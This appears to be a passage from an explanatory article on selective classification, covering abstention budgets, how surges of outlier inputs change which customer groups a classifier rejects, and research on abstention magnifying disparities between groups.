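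Kalai and Kanade also compare this approach with an earlier one called PQ learning, which separately bounds mistakes on test inputs and abstentions on future inputs from the training distribution. Those separate bounds cannot shrink faster than √(d/n). When every abstention adds the same loss, the part of the total loss not due to replaced inputs shrinks roughly as d/n. This theoretical advantage of counting all abstentions together depends on assigning them a loss and does not carry over to a hard cap on their number.

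### Whose photographs get rejected?

A change in the number of outliers can also change which customers the classifier refuses. The photographs in group C show small animals far from the camera, perhaps because their owners live on farms. The classifier correctly labels 80 percent of the cats and dogs in this group and 60 percent in group B.

| Outliers that day | Re-tuned 15% budget: B rejected | Re-tuned 15% budget: C rejected | 5% ID cap: B rejected | 5% ID cap: C rejected |
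|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 400 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The percentages are for cats and dogs only. Under the total budget, a farmer's chance of getting a label depends on how many photographs of foxes and cars other people send. Under the ID cap, it doesn't depend on those photographs, but the model rejects most of the farmers' photographs every day.

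Experiments have found that abstention can affect groups unequally, although they did not test surges of outliers. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence-based abstention on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy on accepted inputs rose as the classifiers abstained more, but the groups with the lowest accuracy often gained little.

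On MultiNLI, where the task was to decide how one sentence relates to another, lowering average coverage from 100 to 50 percent raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the second-worst. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour from photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more.

Jones and colleagues trace this to confident mistakes. One of their tests uses chest X-rays to find fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need treatment. Abstaining on uncertain cases does not help these patients, and using more of the budget to reject outliers would not either.

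They got more even results by training the classifier to have similar accuracy in every group before it abstains on anything. Abstention then improved accuracy in all the groups, but the training needs to know which group each example belongs to. Lenders and colleagues instead divide one rejection budget between uncertain predictions and predictions that look discriminatory, with a separate threshold for each. If the budget is too small to reject all the suspect predictions, their method changes some to the opposite answer. If such a system also had to reject outliers from the same budget, a surge of them could leave fewer reviews for possible discrimination unless the company reserved some for that purpose.
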